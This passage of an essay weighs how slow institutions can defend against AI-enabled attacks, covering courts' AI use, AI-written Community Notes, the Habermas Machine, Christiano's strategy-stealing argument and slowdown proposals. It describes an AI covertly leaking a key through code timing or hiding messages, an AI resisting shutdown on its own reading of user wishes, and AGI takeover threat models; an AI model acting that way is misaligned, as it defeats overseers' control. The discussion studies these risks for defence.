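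More money would help the town's reporter but would not close a gap in trust like the one Gallup found. If the mayor's supporters distrust the newspaper, an accurate story about her appointments may only convince people who already opposed her. AI makes that distrust easier to justify, since the paper may have published columns by an invented writer last year, and the mayor can call any recording a fake.

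Martel and Rand's results show that evidence can still influence people with low trust. The newspaper can also reduce how much readers have to trust it by publishing the material behind a story. If it prints the engineer's warnings in full, with the dates when the mayor's office received them, the mayor's supporters can compare them with the council's records. They may still decide that she was right to ignore the warnings, but they and her opponents would be arguing about the same documents.

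## Changing the strategy or replacing it

The reporter who obtains the engineer's warnings will probably use AI to search them, and the court that hears the engineer's complaint may use AI to summarise them. Premise 6 is that society can keep the two halves of the defensive work apart. The institutions' own use of AI makes this harder, and so do attackers.

### Attacks that cross the boundary

Attackers take whichever route pays best. Suppose a criminal could expect a profit of $1,500 from taking over a utility's pumps, or $1,000 from sending it a forged invoice. Once engineers have proved that the pumps' controllers are secure, the criminal sends the invoice. The proof protects the pumps and cuts the criminal's expected profit by a third, but it doesn't stop the fraud. The fake recording about La Paz's water supply likewise required no access to the water company's computers.

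Losing on one side can also undo a success on the other. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) points out that an attacker who wins outright in one domain may not need to win in the rest. If the mayor stays in office unlawfully, she keeps the town's verified controllers, which will carry out her staff's commands exactly as specified.

Even a checkable task leaves an AI some room to do harm. Thousands of programs would satisfy the specification for the buffer repair, and an AI that secretly served someone else could choose one whose running time leaks a key. David Dalrymple, who until recently ran the Safeguarded AI programme at the British research agency ARIA, would prevent this by asking only for answers that are provably unique. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he gives the example of designing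 a protective mask. People would rank perhaps 50 criteria, from cost and weight down to the smoothness of the surface, so that only one design comes out best and the AI has no room to hide a message in it. He estimates that tasks of this kind generate between 5% and 12% of GDP, which is a lot of work but leaves out most of what a society does.

Premise 6 is false if it means that attackers and tools will stay on one side of the boundary. A weaker version may still be true, in which people make the decisions about value-laden threats and AI helps with the work around those decisions. Many institutions have already started to work this way.

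### AI in judges' chambers

AI could help a slow institution by reducing the time each case takes. The complaints office, for example, can decide 100 filings a week and receives 95, so a decision takes one working day on average. If AI saved a fifth of the work on each filing, the office could decide 125 a week, and the average time would fall to a sixth of a day. But if AI also made complaining easier and filings rose by a quarter, most of that gain would disappear, because the average would go back up to four-fifths of a day.

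Some courts badly need the help. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that speakers at an April 2026 conference described judges who handle more than 100 cases on some mornings, with three-quarters of litigants lacking a lawyer. Florida has introduced a chatbot that guides people without lawyers through court filings in several languages.

Judges use AI mostly for reading and research. LawSites' *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) describes a Northwestern University survey of 502 randomly chosen federal judges, 112 of whom replied. About 62% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. The most common uses were legal research (30%) and document review (15.5%). Few used AI to draft orders or opinions (1.8%), "inform decisions" (4.5%) or "make decisions" (1.8%).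 The last figure represents about two judges, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply.

In the survey, a fifth of the judges formally prohibited AI in their chambers, a third allowed it, and a quarter had no official policy. One judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI to write one on the same question, and ten of the 11 cases the AI cited were fake.

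A mistake like this can end up in a court ruling. A federal judge in Mississippi issued an order temporarily blocking a state law that restricts teaching about diversity in public schools. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) lists the order's errors, including a citation to a nonexistent decision, invented passages of the law, and declarations from fictitious people. The judge acknowledged that a law clerk had used AI, but called the errors "clerical" and said they had not affected the court's core reasoning. The appeals court disagreed. *'Grave Errors': 5th Circ. Boots Judge After AI 'Botch Job'* (Overley, 2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 the appeals court cancelled the judge's later injunction and gave the case to another judge because of his "extraordinarily grave errors".

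The case was about whether the state's law was constitutional, so an invented passage of that law changed what the judge was judging. His defence would have been reasonable if the AI had only misspelt a name. The appeal corrected the error, as the case for premise 4 requires, but it had begun in 2025, so the correction took at least nine months.

### Notes that AI writes and people rate

Community Notes has gone further than the courts in using AI, and it has an explicit rule about which decisions people keep. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed that rule in 2025: both people and AI could write notes, but only people could rate them. X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025.

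Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in June 2026 the largest AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed to the public. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI and built that writer, so they are evaluating their own product. The number of notes shown each day, from people and AI together, rose by 86% in about a year.

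The AI also made better use of the raters' time, which matters because ratings had not kept up with the number of notes. Its notes received 22% of all ratings but made up 52% of published notes. Per rating, it produced about 3.8 times as many published notes as all the other writers combined ((52/22) ÷ (48/78)). It can also start early, although its notes still have to wait for enough raters to agree. Half of the posts in its largest feed were about three hours old or less when they arrived, and a tenth were no more than nine minutes old.

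*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) tested a different AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote about the same posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all marked the AI's notes as helpful more often. The advantage was about ten percentage points in the centre and shrank towards the extremes, especially on the right. But raters who found fault with a note were more likely to call it unnecessary if the AI had written it (37% against 26%), often because it had "corrected" a joke or an opinion. Even deciding whether a post needs correcting requires judging what its author meant and whether readers would be misled.

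Miller and colleagues' AI note writer makes many such judgements before any person sees a note. A filter predicts which posts will end up with a published note and discards most of the rest. In the largest feed, it discarded about a quarter of the posts for which X published a note written by a person, although some of those posts were considered again when more users asked for a note. Once people start rating a note, another model uses their ratings, grouped by the raters' viewpoints, to judge whether the note is likely to fail. It deletes those that are, sometimes after only three or four ratings.

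In the town, such a model would probably delete the note saying that the mayor ignored an engineer's safety warnings, because her supporters reject it. This would save raters' time, since the note was unlikely to be published, but it would also remove a true statement before most raters had seen it. For now people can write the note again, and 30% of the posts with a published note have no AI proposal. If people stopped writing notes, they would still make the final decision on every note, but only among notes that AI had chosen.

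### Group statements from the Habermas Machine

AI can also help people deliberate. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment with the *Habermas Machine*, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a group first write down their opinions on a political question. One language model drafts statements that the group might accept, and a second predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The members criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it.

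*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiment involved 5,734 people in the UK. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The groups were also less divided afterwards. This is good evidence that AI can find wording that people with different views will accept.

The search for that wording involves choices about substance. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that the first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave the minority too much weight. If 70 residents want to sell the water utility and 30 do not, a statement that gives both sides equal space may be easier to accept, but it misreports what the residents think. The political theorist Volpe also objects to making consensus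 the target, because Habermas did not argue that people should deliberate in order to agree. A group that ends in clear disagreement about the utility may have deliberated well.

The experiment also leaves much of the delay in place, because people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. *Habermolt* (2026) makes this point and explores AI representatives that would deliberate on people's behalf. That would remove the delay, but residents would no longer take part, so nobody could check that the result was what they would have concluded.

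### How a summary becomes a judgement

Sorting, translating and summarising are procedural help as long as someone can check the result against the original and correct it without first deciding who should win. Deciding which facts matter, how much weight they deserve or who is right is a judgement of substance. A single summary can shift from procedural help to a judgement of substance.

Suppose the engineer asks the court to order the mayor to pay for the pump repairs. The file is 600 pages long, and the judge's AI system summarises it:

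The engineer sent four warnings about the pumps between January and June. The mayor postponed the repairs after a consultant rated the risk as low.

Both sentences are true, and a judge with only ten minutes might conclude that the mayor had acted responsibly. But the consultant wrote the report in March, and the June warning described the exact flaw that the intruders later used. The AI left out that detail because the four warnings used similar language and it treated them as repeats. With those facts added, the mayor looks careless. Her lawyer would then want the summary to include eight older warnings from the same engineer, all of them false alarms.

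The AI has to leave things out of its summary of the 600 pages. To decide whether to include the false alarms, it needs a view on how seriously the mayor should have taken the June warning, which is the question the judge has to answer. If the judge reads only the summary, the AI may have decided the case without being told to.

The court could give the summary to both sides before the judge reads it, let each add a page, and require the judge to read the original of anything they dispute. This would take time. If it halved the time saved by AI, the complaints office described above could decide 111 filings a week instead of 125. With 95 arriving each week, the mean time to a decision would be about a third of a working day, compared with a whole day without AI. An institution close to its capacity can therefore check its AI carefully and still greatly reduce delays. The checks work less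 well for people without lawyers, who may not notice what the summary left out.

None of this shortens the ten days the mayor needs to prepare her answer. If the harm comes sooner, giving the court AI assistants is not enough.

### Copying the attacker's strategy

A more radical response is to let AI make the value judgements itself and act on them at the attacker's speed. Paul Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption* is an argument that defenders with good AI could keep their share of influence this way. Suppose an AI with harmful goals controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. Whatever the harmful AI does to gain influence, a group of people with equally capable AI and the same resources could do too. If people divided into 99 such groups, each should end up with as much influence as the harmful AI, so people would keep 99%. Their AI would gather money, security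 and other *flexible influence*, which is useful for many purposes, and people could decide later how to use it.

Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, but he thinks it is close enough to be a useful starting point, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not be able to build capable AI that does what they want. Several of the others concern the threats in the second half of the strategy:

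- An attacker can threaten people with an engineered disease, while an AI that needs no air or food has less to fear from the same threat.
- If an AI's goal is whatever its user wants, an attacker can redirect the AI by persuading the user.
- Some ideas may be easier to spread than others, so people with subtler values cannot copy the methods of those with a simple ideology.
- A reckless minority can threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half, but the majority gains nothing by making the same threat.
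- People want to spend resources on living well. If the harmful AI invests everything and people invest only a tenth, it ends up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%.

Copying the rival's tactics is also a poor remedy for persuasion in the town. The mayor's AI could answer the rival's chatbots with its own carefully chosen truths, and the two campaigns might cancel out, but the pensioner would then receive twice as many misleading messages.

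### An obedient AI keeps its user's mistakes

Wei Dai's deeper objection is that people make many mistakes, and an AI that respects its user's wishes will carry them out, whereas a harmful AI doesn't have this handicap. For example, an obedient AI would warn the town's council against selling the water utility to a front company, but would let the sale go ahead if the councillors insisted.

Christiano replied that the user would say something like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control", and the AI would interpret this as the user would on reflection rather than obeying it narrowly. The AI could then use strategies the user would never have thought of. Another objection was that such an AI might resist a real attempt to switch it off if it believed that its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano answered that a well-designed AI should usually be right about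 this, and that "staying in control" also has to mean what the user would mean by it after reflection.

The town therefore has to choose between an AI that defers to the councillors as they are and one that defers to them as they would be after reflection. The first will lose to attackers who exploit the councillors' errors. The second can prevent those errors, but nobody can check its prediction of what the councillors would want. It is the better defender, but under premise 4 the town has most reason to refuse it.

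Christiano's proposal to *separate deliberation from competition* is meant to make that choice less urgent. AI systems would earn money, provide security and, if necessary, fight on people's behalf, while people took as long as they liked to work out what they wanted. People would then direct the influence their AI had gathered. The slow institutions would not need to speed up, because nothing important would depend on how fast they worked.

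Dai doubted that people would deliberate well without competition. He suggested that good habits of reasoning spread partly because societies that lacked them lost wars or fell behind economically, and that without this pressure the habits might decay. He guessed that bad deliberation could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10% from mistakes that wise people could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. Even with his lower estimate, Christiano considered the problem about as important as making AI do what people want.

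Persuasion is the hardest thing to separate, as Christiano acknowledged, because people need to talk to each other to deliberate, and attackers use the same conversations. Elections have a similar problem, because residents choosing between the mayor and her rival are deliberating about what the town should do while the candidates compete for the power to do it. An AI could keep the pumps safe until the residents decide, but someone still has to serve as mayor during that time.

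### Coalitions of well-behaved AI

Even if some AI systems had good judgement, they might fail to stop dangerous ones. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, gives several reasons this could happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust good AGIs enough to let them do what defence requires, and good AGIs may lack resources or act too late to prevent the first dangerous one. Byrnes suggests that only extreme measures might work, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or relying on friendly AGIs that people cannot correct, but he thinks societies are unlikely to adopt them.

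otto.barten and Martin note that the law also makes defence harder, because a defensive AI whose owners answer to the courts cannot break into other people's computers, whereas an attacker can. An AI acting as a police force could intervene only after somebody had broken a law, so it could not stop a system that gained power by lawful persuasion. Defenders have advantages too, including money, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities, and otto.barten and Martin conclude that the balance is uncertain.

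Dalrymple has become much more optimistic. His earlier work assumed that AI was dangerous and that governments would make everyone with enough computing power use it safely. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he no longer expects governments to agree on this, and that he now expects dangerous AI to appear. But he expects many good AI systems too, and thinks they can cooperate because they are "good in the same way", while dangerous systems differ in how they are dangerous. He now sees formal verification partly as a way for good systems to prove things to each other. He would like power to rest with a council of five to 31 groups of AI systems with different training and cultural backgrounds, so that one traitor would not matter.

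His confidence comes mainly from conversations. For years he tested each new model for wisdom with private questions, and in 2025 the answers began to satisfy him. He put the chance of catastrophe above 70% in 2022 and now puts it below 5%. In *Dialogue*, a written exchange, he explains that strategic ability does not guarantee good morals, but the most efficient way to acquire it involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent. He thinks this makes good behaviour much easier to achieve than he once believed.

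Other people cannot easily check this, and Dalrymple admits that he "can't even transfer the evidence". A model that had only learned to imitate wise-sounding people would give much the same answers. Anthropic's model Fable 5, which wrote the introduction to the interview, made this point about its own agreement with him. Proofs would not settle the matter either. One AI could prove to another that it runs a certain program or will keep its data secret, but if premise 3 is right, it could not prove that it has good judgement about the mayor, because no specification of such judgement exists. Systems that were good in the same way might also make the same mistakes.

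A modest version of the second response avoids most of these problems. AI could make quick, reversible decisions where almost everyone shares the relevant values, and people could review them afterwards. Stopping the fraudulent $1.5 million bank transfer was such a decision. Blocking the rival's chatbots in the last week of the campaign would not be, because half the town would object and nobody could restore the lost campaign time.

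### Three ways to slow the attackers

Instead of making the defence faster, governments could slow the development of the AI that attackers will use. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter does not specify how long any slowdown should last.

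In November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a company that built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

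Buterin's idea in *d/acc* is the most drastic. Governments would set up a way in advance to cut the world's available computing by 90% to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that stops the hardware from running unless three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, each provide a signature every week. The same signatures would work for every device, so the signers could not exempt a favoured country or army. Consumer laptops would be unaffected.

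The design helps slow institutions because the hardware stops if officials fail to agree, so a deadlock would slow the AI within a week. Most emergency powers, by contrast, require officials to agree before anything happens.

The same feature makes accidental shutdowns likely. If each body had a 1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, because of a dispute or a mistake, the chance of at least one unplanned shutdown in a year would be about 79% (1 − 0.99^156). The bodies would have to be far more reliable than that. The town's defence against power threats would also create a new one, because any of the bodies could threaten to withhold its signature to get something else it wanted.

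David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, usually by making it hard for smaller rivals to compete. The charge has some force. Large companies can pay for evaluators and risk assessments more easily than new ones can. Anthropic is one of the leading companies, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown.

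The waiting period is harder to explain this way, since it would hurt the leading company most. A rival three months behind could use those months to catch up. Legislators could also keep the wait and reject the parts that protect established companies, for example by applying the rules only to the most capable models and having the government pay for the testing. Amodei's interest in the plan is a reason to examine its details, but it doesn't show that a slower pace would be bad for the town.

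Dalrymple's objection applies to all three proposals. He thinks a mutual slowdown is technically possible but no longer in the interest of the main players, because China has a credible programme to make its own advanced chips and may not need to accept limits, though a major disaster might change that. He thinks the United States and China could still agree to restrict their strongest models to approved organisations, since both could keep competing. Such a deal would slow attackers without slowing development, but the town's utility would have to wait for approval.

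### What ninety days or two years would buy

| What an institution did | Time taken | Fits within 60 to 90 days? | Fits within one to two years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US regulator banned AI voices in robocalls | 18 days | Yes | Yes |
| California court suspended one measure against Anthropic | 27 days | Yes | Yes |
| Judge dismissed the *Mendones* case after the hearing | 89 days | Barely | Yes |
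| Washington court gave its final ruling on Anthropic | 210 days | No | Yes |
| British ombudsman's longest quoted wait | 8 months | No | Yes |
| British ombudsman trained a new caseworker | 10 months | No | Yes |
| Committee finished a minor change to the evidence rules | 11 months | No | Yes |
| OpenAI exposed Iran's invented journalists | About 15 months | No | Only in the second year |

Amodei's wait is long enough for institutions to make urgent decisions but too short for most final rulings, new staff or new rules. It is better suited to checkable tasks such as patching software. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw reported by Project Glasswing, so within 90 days they could fix many of the flaws that a new model found if they received its reports at the start. The wait would also recur with each much stronger model. If such models would otherwise appear every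 six months, a 75-day wait would lengthen the interval to about eight and a half months, giving institutions 40% more time to adapt to each one.

Buterin's one-to-two-year restriction on industrial computing hardware would cover nearly everything in the table, but it would stop many defenders too. The search for software flaws would slow down, because the large models that do it run on the same hardware. Persuasion campaigns would be slowed less, since small open models that run on a laptop can already change people's minds. Buterin himself calls the measure a stopgap, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

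A slowdown also gives institutions more time to prepare, but not more time to react to an attack. If chatbots mislead the pensioner in the last week of a campaign, the court still has only that week to act, however long ago the newest model appeared. A pause would help her only if the town had used it to write a disclosure rule, train staff at the election office and agree on who may order a correction.

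Institutions do not always use the time they have. American judges still have no new rule on deepfake evidence after three years of discussion. Buterin expects people to work much harder in an emergency and thinks a year in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a century of complacency. Even at its normal pace, the British ombudsman could train its extra caseworkers within a year.
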